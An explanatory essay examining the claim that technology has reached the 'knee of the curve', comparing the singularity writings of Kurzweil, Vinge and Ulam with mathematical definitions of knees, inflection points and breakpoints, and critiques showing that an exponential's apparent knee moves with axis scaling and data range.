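# The "Knee of the Curve" in Technological Growth, and Whether Change Will Appear Instantaneous

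## What is meant by saying that technology has reached the knee of the curve?

The "knee of the curve" is the part of a rising graph where an almost level line seems to bend and climb steeply. Some authors call an upward bend an elbow, but "knee" is the usual word in writing about the future of technology. Since about 2000 the phrase has stood for the view that technology improved slowly for thousands of years, with each improvement helping to produce the next, and that people alive today have reached the stage at which this process becomes explosive. The best-known holder of this view is the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. The idea is part of a wider literature on the technological singularity, a predicted period in which technology changes too fast for people to follow or foresee. Writers on the singularity also tend to predict that the coming decades will bring more change than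 all earlier history, and that the change will be so fast that it looks instantaneous. Most of the argument starts from how a quantity grows when it keeps doubling.

### Adding and multiplying

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each equal period, as savings do when someone puts £100 a year into a tin box. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, like money left in an account at 7 per cent annual interest. The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same. At 7 per cent it is a little over ten years, whether the account is going from £1,000 to £2,000 or from £1 million to £2 million.

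A quantity that starts at N₀ and has doubling time T equals N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. If it grows by a fraction r each year, then T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, so T is about 10.2 years when r = 0.07.

The amount added is the change per unit of time, and the growth rate is that change as a share of the present level. The account always grows at 7 per cent a year, but the interest rises from £70 a year on the first £1,000 to £700 a year on £10,000. The tin box receives the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls from 10 per cent when it holds £1,000 to 1 per cent when it holds £10,000. Writers on technology often use "rate" for both, so it helps to check which one they mean.

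The table below shows a quantity doubling seven times and gives the height of each point on two sheets of graph paper. The first sheet has a linear scale, with one millimetre for each unit. The second has a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, and each doubling takes up 20 millimetres.

| Doublings so far | Amount | Added since the row above | Growth rate per doubling time | Height on the linear scale | Height on the logarithmic scale |
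|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 2 mm | 20 mm |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 4 mm | 40 mm |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 8 mm | 60 mm |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 100% | 16 mm | 80 mm |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 100% | 32 mm | 100 mm |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 100% | 64 mm | 120 mm |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 100% | 128 mm | 140 mm |

On the linear sheet, the first four doublings stay within the bottom eighth of the graph, and the last one fills the top half. On the logarithmic sheet, the same numbers form a straight line. Its slope depends only on the doubling time, with a shorter doubling time giving a steeper line. If the points on a logarithmic sheet curve upward, the doubling time is shrinking and the growth is faster than exponential.

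Kurzweil tells a parable with the same numbers in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. A man stays at home to keep lily pads from covering his lake. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only tiny patches, and he goes on holiday while they cover less than 1 per cent of the water. He comes back a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, which is enough for them to grow from about 0.8 per cent of the lake to all of it.

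His real example of the same mistake is the sequencing of the human genome. In 1990, by Kurzweil's account, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome. They doubted that anyone could finish the job in the planned fifteen years, and it seemed natural to them that it would take a century or more. But if the yearly output had doubled every year, the finished share after n years would have been (2ⁿ − 1)/10,000. That is 1.3 per cent after seven years, nearly half the planned time, and it passes 100 per cent early in the fourteenth year.

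Kurzweil calls the biochemists' way of looking ahead the "intuitive linear" view. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives two reasons why people hold it. A short stretch of an exponential curve is almost straight, and recent experience dominates memory, so the present pace feels normal. His example is the early Internet. During the 1980s it grew from 20,000 nodes (connected computers) to 80,000 in two years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and the effect was conspicuous. The number of nodes doubled twice in each period, but the first added 60,000 nodes and the second added 60 million. Kurzweil plotted the number of Internet hosts on both linear and logarithmic scales, and commented that the explosion looks like a surprise on the linear chart but was predictable from the logarithmic one.

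### The claims in their authors' words

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, written by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that this progress gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For instance, one divided by x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Ulam spent a single sentence on the idea and gave no date, cause or graph for it. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, although Kurzweil later printed a shortened version as a quotation from von Neumann.

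Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that such an intelligence would make progress much faster, including progress in creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this change to the earlier step from animals to humans. Animals adapt to a problem about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can test solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such tests at far higher speed would outpace humans in the same way.

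Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the change would throw away all previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye, an exponential runaway". Elsewhere he was looser about the timing, and asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhumanly intelligent machine. He observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the matter. Without it, he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His argument involves no knee of the curve, because the break comes when a superhumanly intelligent machine exists, wherever that falls on a graph.

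To show the effect of repeated doubling, Kurzweil retells a story in which the emperor of China offers the inventor of chess a reward. The inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares he has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the emperor begins to take notice. The second half of the board brings the total to 18 million trillion grains. At ten grains to the square inch, growing that much would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included. Kurzweil places his own time just past the halfway point of the board ("that's about where we stand now"), because computers had by then gone through slightly more than 32 doublings of performance since the first programmable machines of the Second World War.

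Kurzweil mentioned the knee later in the same essay, when he discussed the economy. He argued that forecasts that assume steady growth work for a while, because the early part of an exponential trend looks linear, but break down once the trend reaches "the knee of the curve". He thought American productivity, or output per worker, was just entering this phase. It had grown at 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and then at 2.4 per cent, and he cited 5.3 per cent for one quarter in 2000.

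Kurzweil put it more broadly in a talk that *Partisan Review* printed as part of *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). He said that exponential trends start so slowly that nothing appears to be happening, and "then suddenly there's a veritable explosion" at the knee. He added that "we're now achieving that knee" in many fields at once, and pointed to the meeting of biology and information science. *The Six Epochs* (2005) defines the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable". It says that the capacity of information technology was beginning to reach the knee, as was the pace at which fundamental technical approaches replace one another, which Kurzweil calls the paradigm-shift rate.

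Kurzweil uses "knee of the curve" to refer to several different quantities, and the chapter's illustration does not show which one he means. It shows a straight line and an exponential one, with the label "Knee of curve". The vertical axis measures "Technology Capability" from 0 to 160 and the horizontal axis measures time from 0 to 10, without units or dates.

Some of the growth Kurzweil describes is faster than exponential. When he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and gives equations for it.

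The boldest wording about speed comes from self-described Singularitarians, who wanted to bring the singularity about. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, written for readers already friendly to such ideas, begins with a list of shrinking intervals. Language took millions of years to develop, the printing press a few more millennia, the digital computer a few centuries and the Internet a couple of decades. Worley reasons that if the series continues, a time must come when progress takes "essentially no time at all", and defines the singularity as that time, when technology "progresses infinitely fast".

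The proposed mechanism is a loop in which an artificial intelligence designs a processor twice as fast as the one it runs on, moves to the new processor, and designs the next doubling in half the time. The doubling time therefore halves with every round, whereas it stays constant in the examples of the lily pads and the grains of rice.

### Finite growth and the human point of view

Kurzweil makes a weaker claim than Worley. He describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, in which technology appears to grow at infinite speed, but adds that in mathematical terms "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". The abrupt break exists "from our currently limited perspective". He stresses "currently" because he expects people to merge with their technology, become far more intelligent, and so keep up with its growth. In *The Six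 Epochs* (2005), he again predicts that growth will remain finite, though by the middle of the century it will be so steep "as to appear essentially vertical", and that "unenhanced biological humanity" will see a rupture.

"Growth rate" in these passages seems to mean the slope of the curve on a linear scale, or the amount added per year. In ordinary exponential growth, that amount keeps increasing while the percentage growth rate stays constant. In the double exponential growth that Kurzweil also describes, both increase.

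He warns against expecting too much too soon. In the 2005 chapter, he writes that exponential growth gains speed over time but "is not instantaneous". His example is the stock-market bubble of 1997 to 2000. By his account, the use of the Internet and online trade grew smoothly through the boom and the bust, but investors had priced shares as if the growth would arrive all at once. He sees the same error in the railway boom of the 1830s.

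### Three separate claims

These texts treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence and could be true without the others. For example, a flood can arrive overnight without being larger than any earlier flood, and a country can change beyond recognition over eighty years without its residents being able to identify the day it changed.

To say that technology has reached the knee of the curve is to claim that its growth curve has a bend and that we are at the bend now. Testing this requires choosing a quantity to measure, defining what counts as a bend, and showing from measurements that the bend falls in the present rather than in 1900 or 2100. Kurzweil's definition complicates the test because it depends on when a trend becomes noticeable, which can happen much earlier for engineers than for everyone else.

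The claim that one generation will see more change than all earlier generations combined compares two totals. It requires a unit of change that fits both the plough and the microchip, and a way to add up change over thousands of years. Kurzweil used similar wording in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, where he wrote that the twenty-first century would see 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the time, far more than all of recorded history. The period he used there was a century, but a year earlier he had used a shorter one, writing that the first twenty years of the twentieth century saw more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth.

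The claim that change will look instantaneous is as much about observers as about technology. Testing it means comparing how long a change takes from beginning to end with how quickly people notice it, understand it and adjust. Worley wrote of progress that really takes no time, while Vinge's blink of an eye and Kurzweil's vertical line describe how a fast but finite process would appear to present-day humans. Kurzweil wrote that once scientists are a million times more intelligent than today's and think a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. His arithmetic is about right for the speed alone, since a million hours is 114 years.

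## How do mathematicians and statisticians define a knee, an inflection point and a breakpoint?

To tell whether a growth curve is bending now, we need a rule for finding a bend. Popular writing uses "knee", "inflection point" and "breakpoint" interchangeably. An inflection point is where a curve changes from bending upward to bending downward, or the reverse. A breakpoint is a date at which the process behind the data changes, so that one trend line no longer fits both sides. Specialists mix the words too. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022), a warning to data analysts, describes the sharp corner in a chart, which is a knee, as "a clear inflection".

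### Where a curve bends most

Engineers have used the word "knee" since at least 1913, when John Alan Terrell wrote of "how near the 'knee' of the curve the iron is" in a study of voltage control at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Iron magnetises easily at first and then approaches saturation, so a stronger current adds little magnetism past the knee. By 1971 the unabridged Webster's dictionary defined a knee as "an abrupt change in direction in a curve".

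In engineering, a knee usually marks diminishing returns. *The 'knee of a curve'* (1999), by Clayton Thomas and Bob Sheldon, discusses the term's use in military spending decisions, where the knee is the point beyond which the curve flattens and additional money buys less and less. Futurists use the word for the opposite bend, from flat to steep. *Kneeliverse* (2025), by Antunes, Estro and colleagues, describes software for finding such points and mentions a convention that reserves "knee" for downward bends. Under that convention, Kurzweil's knee would be called an elbow.

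The geometric definition puts the knee where curvature is greatest. The curvature of a curve y(x) is

κ = |y″| / (1 + y′²)^(3/2),

where y′ is the slope and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Curvature measures how sharply the direction turns for each unit of distance along the curve. A straight line has curvature zero, and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r everywhere. The denominator is needed because a given change of slope turns the direction much less on a steep stretch than on a flat one. Thomas and Sheldon set a second definition beside this one, based on the area between the curve and its upper bound. They concluded that the knee gives useful clues but is "by no means conclusive".

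Worthing and Geffner (1943), in *Treatment of experimental data*, objected to writers who saw significance in a "so-called knee" whose location was "a function of the chosen coordinate scales". Redrawing a graph twice as tall doubles every slope but leaves the 1 in the denominator of the curvature formula unchanged, so the point of greatest curvature can move.

*Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026) measures a related effect in S-shaped curves that track how plants turn green over a season. One way to date the start of greening is to find where curvature changes fastest. On the same curve, that point lay 9.2, 8.7 or 2.9 per cent of the way from bottom to top, depending on how the axes were scaled. Landmarks based on the third derivative, the rate at which y″ changes, did not depend on the scaling.

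### The quarrel over queues

Computer engineers have argued about knees for decades, because many of them use one to decide how heavily to load a machine. The standard case is a single server whose requests arrive at random and take random amounts of time. The average response time is R = S / (1 − u), where S is the average time to serve one request and u is utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. A request takes 2S on average when the server is busy half the time, 4S at 75 per cent and 10S at 90 per cent. Engineers traditionally put the knee at about 70 per cent.

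In *Does the Knee in a Queuing Curve Exist*, Ley (2009) recounts asking a conference speaker to define this knee and getting no answer. He then plots the same curve at two vertical scales, and the bend appears to lie at about 70 per cent in one chart and above 90 per cent in the other.

The curvature formula reproduces both figures. On a square chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to M service times, the curve is a hyperbola that bends most sharply where its drawn slope equals 1, at u = 1 − 1/√M. The knee is therefore at 68 per cent if the axis stops at 10 service times and at 90 per cent if it stops at 100. The traditional figure is about where people would see the knee on a chart that stops near ten service times.

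Ley collected ten definitions from colleagues and published work. The table gives the results of some of them for the single-server queue.

| Definition of the knee | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Steepest slope | 100% |
| Greatest curvature, with one service time drawn as long as the whole utilisation axis | 0% |
| Response time starts to rise faster than utilisation, in percentage terms | 50% |
| Lowest ratio of response time to utilisation | 50% |
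| End of the stretch that a straight line fits well (R² of about 0.9) | 69% |
| The same, with a stricter standard of fit (R² of 0.95) | 57% |
| Average wait is twice the service time | 67% |

The definitions that gave roughly 70 per cent did so only because someone had picked a suitable threshold, and Ley concluded that the knee was a myth.

Gunther (2009), in *Mind Your Knees and Queues*, replied that a knee does exist if the word means a point where the slope jumps. His example is a machine that wraps boxes on a conveyor belt. If the boxes arrive at equal intervals and each takes the same time to wrap, no queue forms until the machine is constantly busy, and then the boxes suddenly pile up. Random arrivals smooth out that corner, so the curve Ley studied has no knee of this kind.

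Gunther found another corner in systems with a fixed number of users, who each wait for a reply, think, and then send the next request. With few users, the response time R stays near S. With many, it approaches the line R = NS − Z, where N is the number of users and Z is the thinking time. The lines R = S and R = NS − Z cross at N = (S + Z)/S, which is 41 users if S is 2 seconds and Z is 80 seconds. The real curve rounds off this corner, so it passes slightly away from the crossing point.

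In *Thinking Clearly about Performance*, Millsap argues for placing the knee where the ratio of response time to utilisation is lowest, because this balances speed against the amount of work done. The position of this point does not depend on the scale of the axes, so Worthing and Geffner's complaint does not apply, but it does depend on the choice of ratio. Gunther considers the resulting 50 per cent limit wasteful, and argues that the right limit depends on how long people are willing to wait. Millsap answers that users also dislike variation, and that small changes in load have large effects on a busy server. For example, raising utilisation from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the response time from 50 service times to 100.

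The dispute is mostly about how to treat a smooth curve. Ley and Gunther agree that the single-server curve has no special point of its own, and Millsap's knee comes from a judgement about costs. If technological growth follows a smooth curve, a knee in it would need a similar justification.

### Finding a knee by computer

In 2011 Ville Satopää, Jeannie Albrecht, David Irwin and Barath Raghavan published Kneedle, a method that avoids the choice of units by rescaling every curve to fit the same square. kneed's *API Reference*, the documentation for a version written in the Python programming language, gives the procedure:

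1. Draw a smooth line through the data. The Python version can join the points with straight segments or fit a polynomial.
2. Rescale both axes so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. Flip the curve if necessary, so that it rises and bends downward. The user has to tell the program which way the original bends.
4. Subtract the diagonal, which leaves the difference d = y − x at each point.
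5. Find the peaks of d. Each peak is a candidate knee.
6. Accept a candidate if d then falls by more than S times the average spacing between the points, before d reaches a low point and turns up again. S is the sensitivity setting (not the service time above), and its default is 1.

Suppose a workshop's output grows as the square root of its staff, from 0 to 100 people. The rescaled curve is y = √x, and √x − x is greatest at x = 0.25, so the knee is at 25 people. With measurements only at every tenth person, the greatest difference is 0.248, at 30 people. The average spacing is 0.1, so when S is 1 the threshold is 0.248 − 0.1 = 0.148. The difference drops below that at 70 people, so the program identifies 30 as the knee. When S is 3, the threshold is below zero and the program finds no knee.

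If we extend the same curve to 400 people, Kneedle again finds the knee a quarter of the way along, which is now at 100 people. Rescaling stops the knee from depending on the units but makes it depend on where the data end. The point of greatest curvature is at zero staff in both cases.

The definitions can also give different points on real measurements. *PyelogP* (2026) uses a distance-based knee to help estimate the heaviest load a clay has borne. This knee lies close to the point of greatest curvature for clay from Wallaceburg, but far from it for a silty clay from the Beaufort Sea, because that clay's curve bends most sharply at its end.

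The program's answer can be meaningless if the user specifies the wrong direction of bend. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes how researchers used a related detector, built for curves that bend downward, on curves that bend upward. On 260 noisy test curves running from 1 to 64, it always returned 1, 2, 63 or 64. The corrected detector found the right corner in all 180 test curves made of straight segments.

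Schubert tested Kneedle on cluster analysis, in which a program sorts data into k groups and analysts look for a bend in the graph of error against k. Kneedle gave the right answer for data with three well-separated groups. For data with 25 groups, it returned 8 when the graph ran to k = 50 and 10 when it ran to k = 100. It also returned 4 or 5 for evenly scattered points with no groups. A knee found by a program like Kneedle is therefore weak evidence that the data contain anything special at that point.

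Antunes and colleagues compared Kneedle with three other methods on small artificial data sets. Kneedle had the lowest average error, 2.8, but its errors in test cases labelled 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. If those labels are the correct answers, Kneedle may have returned 4 almost every time. To illustrate the elbow method, the researchers also divided measurements of 150 irises into six groups, although the flowers belong to three species.

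The main addition in Antunes and colleagues' library is a method for finding several knees in one curve. The program finds a knee, cuts the curve there, and repeats the search on any piece that is not close enough to a straight line. It can simplify the curve first, which in one example reduced about 250,000 points to 20, and it can discard minor or redundant knees afterwards. The library also includes the Z-Method, which looks for unusually large values of the second derivative. If a technology's growth curve has several such bends, anyone who calls one of them "the" knee needs a reason for choosing it.

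### Inflection points

Mathematicians define an inflection point exactly, as a point where the second derivative, y″, changes sign. If a car speeds up from one traffic light and then brakes for the next, a graph of its distance against time bends upward while it gains speed and downward while it slows. The inflection point is the moment of highest speed. A point where y″ = 0 is not always an inflection point. For example, the curve y = x⁴ has y″ = 0 at x = 0 but bends upward on both sides.

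Redrawing a graph in different units does not move an inflection point, because stretching either axis multiplies y″ by a positive number, which cannot change its sign. Switching to a logarithmic scale can move it, because that changes the shape of the curve.

An exponential curve has no inflection point on a linear or logarithmic scale. For y = N₀ × 2^(t/T), the second derivative on a linear scale is (ln 2 / T)² × y, which is positive at every date. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line, so its second derivative is always zero.

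When a rising curve has been bending upward, its next inflection point is where the yearly gains peak and start to shrink, which on a logistic curve happens halfway to the ceiling. Writers on business and technology often use the term instead for the moment when growth takes off. An upturn after a slowdown is also an inflection point, but the growth before it was not exponential. An inflection point is a poor place to look for a knee, because on a smooth curve y″ passes through zero there, so the curvature is zero.

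### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is a change in the process that produces the data, such as a factory installing a faster machine. In a comment on *Response Time Knees and Queues* (2009), a Performance Dynamics blog post about the queueing dispute, Gunther wrote that a sudden change of slope in measured data implies that the system's dynamics have changed dramatically.

Statisticians often look for such a change with segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at an estimated date. For a quantity y that grows exponentially, they fit the lines on a logarithmic scale:

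log₂ y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

Here τ is the date of the break. The quantity doubles b times a year before τ and b + c times a year afterwards, so c = 0 means no break. For each possible τ, a computer finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the lines and the data. It then keeps the τ with the smallest sum.

The next table shows an invented quantity that doubles every two years until year 4 and every year after that, apart from small measurement errors. The last column gives the total squared error when the two lines meet in that year.

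| Year | Amount | Doublings since year 0 | Squared error with a break in this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | – |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.129 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 0.162 |
| 6 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 0.468 |
| 7 | 32.0 | 5.0 | – |
| 8 | 59.7 | 5.9 | – |

Fitting two straight lines that meet in year 4, instead of a single line, reduces the squared error from 0.930 to 0.055. The two lines have slopes of 0.51 and 0.98 doublings a year, so the estimated doubling time falls from 2.0 years to 1.0. On a linear graph of the amounts, the curve would seem to start rising sharply around year 6, two years after the actual change.

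Allowing a bend can never make the best fit worse, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The F-statistic compares the improvement with the remaining error. Nine data points minus three fitted numbers (a, b and c) leaves six degrees of freedom, so F = (0.930 − 0.055) / (0.055/6), or about 96. If growth had no break and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F for a date chosen in advance would exceed 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time.

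Searching over dates calls for a stricter test, because each extra date adds another chance of a false alarm. Five independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false alarm 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Tests of neighbouring years overlap, so the true figure here is lower, though still above 5 per cent. A simple safeguard is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of dates tested, which raises the required F from 5.99 to 13.7. An F of 10 would then support a break in a year named beforehand but not in a year found by searching. Testing a year because it stands out on the graph also counts as searching. The invented data pass the stricter test easily, but errors in real data often persist from one year to the next, which makes false breaks more common.

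Schubert raises a similar objection in cluster analysis, where the usual F-test is invalid because the program has already moved the centres of the groups to wherever they fit best. One solution is to create many artificial data sets without a break, search each in the same way, and see how often chance produces an equally good result. *The elbow statistic* (2026) does this for elbows, comparing those in real data with those in data that have no groups. The test correctly identified three groups in a test set with several clustering methods, but its results depended on what kind of data was used to represent a lack of structure.

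The choice of scale matters here too. The L-method, included in Antunes and colleagues' library, also fits two straight lines and keeps the split with the smallest error. On a linear scale, two lines will fit a smoothly bending curve better than one even if the process never changed.

A logarithmic scale does not remove this problem if growth is faster than exponential. A parabola, which represents a gradually shrinking doubling time, fits the third column of the table with a squared error of only 0.112. The two lines have a smaller error, 0.055, but they need one more fitted number, the break date. Nine points are too few to say with confidence whether growth changed speed in year 4 or had been speeding up all along.

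## Does an exponential curve have a knee?

A chart of exponential growth on a linear scale nearly always has a visible bend. The date of the bend depends on how the chart is drawn, so the bend is not a fact about technology. Changing the units can move it by decades, and adding new data moves it forward, so it always seems to have happened recently.

### Changing the units

Suppose a country has one robot in year 0 and the number doubles every two years. We can write the number as y = a·e^(kt), where a is the number in year 0 and k is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, here about 0.347. The slope is s = a·k·e^(kt), and the second derivative is k times the slope, so the curvature formula becomes

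κ = k·s / (1 + s²)^(3/2).

As the slope increases from zero, curvature rises until s = 1/√2, or about 0.71, and then falls. The curve reaches that slope at

t = (1/k) · ln(1/(√2·a·k)).

If one robot takes up as much length on the chart as one year, the knee comes at year 2.1. Counting robots in thousands divides a by 1,000, which moves the knee later by ln(1000)/k, or about ten doubling times (20 years).

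| Unit on the vertical axis | Date of the knee | Robots in the country at that date |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | Year 2.1 | 2 |
| A thousand robots | Year 22.0 | 2,040 |
| A million robots | Year 41.9 | 2.04 million |

The height of an exponential curve is its slope divided by k, so the knee comes at about 2.04 units, whatever the unit is. If the knee marked the start of the robot age, counting robots individually would put that start at about the second robot. The unit of time also matters, since measuring in months instead of years moves the knee in the first row to year 9.2.

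### Adding new data

In practice, people stretch the axes until the data fill the page, and Kneedle does much the same when it rescales a curve to fit a square. Let W be the length of the record in years, and x the fraction of it that has passed. After rescaling, the height of the exponential is

(e^(kWx) − 1) / (e^(kW) − 1).

The gap between this curve and the diagonal is widest where the two are parallel. Setting the slope to 1 gives

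x = ln((e^(kW) − 1)/(kW)) / (kW).

Other definitions lead to the same point. *cal_knee_point*, a routine for "exponential-like" curves in the statistical language R, picks the point on the curve farthest from a straight line between its two ends. Springer's summary of a chapter by Kurzweil describes the knee as the point where the curve changes from "largely horizontal to largely vertical". On a square chart, that would be where the slope passes 45 degrees.

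For the robots, the formula gives these dates:

| Length of the record | Date of the knee | Years from the knee to the end | Level at the knee, as a share of the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Year 14.4 | 5.6 | 14% |
| 40 years | Year 32.4 | 7.6 | 7% |
| 60 years | Year 51.2 | 8.8 | 5% |

An analyst in year 20 would conclude that robots took off around year 14. If the doubling time stayed the same, an analyst in year 40 would put the takeoff around year 32. Year 14 would then lie on the flat part of the chart, at about one seven-thousandth of its full height. Using the sharpest bend on the same square charts does not solve the problem, because it only moves the dates half a doubling time earlier, to years 13.4 and 31.4.

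Any rule that locates the knee by the shape of the curve gives a date that depends on which years the chart covers. Exponential growth with doubling time T multiplies a quantity by 2^(s/T) over any period of s years. A chart covering 1986 to 2006 is therefore identical to one covering 2006 to 2026, apart from the numbers on the axes. A rule that puts the knee at 2000 on the first chart, six years before the right-hand edge, must put it at 2020 on the second.

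The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson made this point in 2004 in a comment under his blog post *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock*. He wrote that on almost any subject the knee seems to lie in the recent past, and that if we wait five years and plot again, it will have moved forward five years. The knee moves exactly five years if the new chart covers the same number of years as the old one. If the new chart keeps the old starting date, extending the robots' record from 20 to 25 years moves the knee forward 4.4 years.

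In the post, Jurvetson expected rapid progress, with as much technological change by 2020 as in the whole of the twentieth century. But he objected to identifying the knee in hindsight, since a successful company can usually point to its own founding or first product as the event that produced it.

When Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, readers raised the same objection on blogs, that an exponential curve has no knee. *The Singularity Myth* (2006), by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, brought the objection into an academic journal. Modis plotted the same exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He argued that no region of the curve can be singled out, because the curve always grows by the same percentage.

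### The vertical part moves too

The technology writer Kevin Kelly extended the objection from the knee to the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on his site The Technium in 2006 and reposted in 2026. He argued that if the singularity is where an exponential looks vertical, it will be near the end of any chart, whenever the chart ends. In his 2026 introduction, he wrote that people still believe they are living through a singularity, which he called "an ongoing illusion".

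Kelly later added drawings by Philip Winston that illustrate the argument. The first shows a curve that becomes vertical in 30 years. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the point that looked vertical lies on the flat part, and a new vertical stretch appears at the end.

If a quantity doubles every year, its curve on a square chart of 30 years ends at an angle of 87 degrees to the horizontal. On a square chart of 40 years, the same curve rises at less than 2 degrees at year 30, even though the growth rate in that year is the same on both charts.

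One of Kelly's other arguments fails. Kurzweil had plotted the time between major events, from the origin of life to the computer, against how long ago they happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes. Kelly reproduced the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of this graph, which seemed to put the singularity at the present day. He added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a similar graph in 1800 and reached the same conclusion about his own time.

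Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". A straight line can be extended when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, as long as the technology does not reach its limits. But a logarithmic axis that counts years before the present cannot go past the present, so a line extended along it always points there. Kurzweil said he meant the graph to show only that change had accelerated. His correction does not affect Winston's drawings, which use linear axes.

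### A doubling time is a real scale

Exponential curves are not "scale-free", though critics of the knee often say they are. In a scale-free relationship, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by some fixed factor. For example, if y = c/x, doubling x always halves y. In exponential growth, the second factor varies. If the number of robots doubles every 2 years, doubling the time elapsed from 2 years to 4 doubles the number of robots, but doubling it from 20 years to 40 multiplies the number by 1,024.

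The scale of an exponential is its doubling time. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten describes the doubling time and the percentage growth rate as the two natural measures of an exponential's speed.

A moving knee doesn't show whether a curve has a hidden scale. The blog post *Knee surgery* (2011) plots the curve x × y = 6,100,000, which roughly matched how often a program had to clear out its memory. This curve is scale-free, and its knee also moves when the axes change. With equal scales on both axes, the sharpest bend is at x = 2,470. Squeezing the horizontal axis to a quarter of its length moves the bend to x = 4,940.

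An exponential has the same doubling time throughout, so its growth rate does not distinguish one year from another. This is a problem for another claim in Jurvetson's post, that disruptive change used to take generations and was now beginning to happen within a single career. If the doubling time is always two years, a 40-year career contains 20 doublings whenever it starts. Change that once took generations can happen within a career only if the doubling time shrinks, and then growth is faster than exponential.

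### The knee as a threshold

Kurzweil defends the knee better in his reply to Kelly. He agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but says it becomes explosive when it reaches "transformative levels". His example is again the Internet. Its doublings interested only a few thousand scientists when it had tens of thousands of nodes, but they had far greater consequences once it had tens of millions.

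On this view, the knee is the date on which a quantity passes some important level M. If the quantity starts at N₀ and has doubling time T, that date is

t = T · log₂(M/N₀).

This formula does not depend on the chart's axes, so redrawing the chart does not change the date. Disagreements about M also have a fairly small effect on the date when growth is fast. If one person considers 10 million nodes transformative and another 100 million, their dates differ by 3.3 doubling times, or 3.3 years for an Internet that doubles every year.

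But the level M has to come from outside the curve. For the Internet, the obvious source is the limited number of people in the world to connect. A level for computer speed is harder to find. In a comment on Felten's post, Kevin Kenny argued that people mostly perceive proportional changes. A clerk might take a minute over a ledger entry, an adding machine a couple of seconds, and a punched-card tabulator a hundredth of a second. Each step is a huge improvement, but an extra 100 operations a second would go unnoticed on a machine that already does a billion. If the benefits of speed depend on ratios, every doubling is about equally useful and there is no special level to reach.

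A natural threshold is the point when a technology first affects most people's lives. The pocket calculator and the Internet reached that point at different times, so each technology would have its own knee. This threshold also replaces the exponential with a different curve, the share of people who use the technology, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. If that share follows a logistic curve from zero to 100 per cent, its inflection point comes when half the population has the technology, so "most people" marks the middle of the spread rather than its beginning.

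We could also define the knee by what people expected. *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), a blog post about one of his talks, puts it at the point when "everyone wakes up" to the fact that growth was not linear. The post describes how promoters of a new technology predict linear growth, early results fall short, and people declare the technology dead shortly before it overtakes the forecast. The date of the knee then depends on the forecast. If promoters had promised two extra robots a year from year 0, our country would have caught up with the promise in year 8.3. If they had promised four, it would have caught up in year 11.0.

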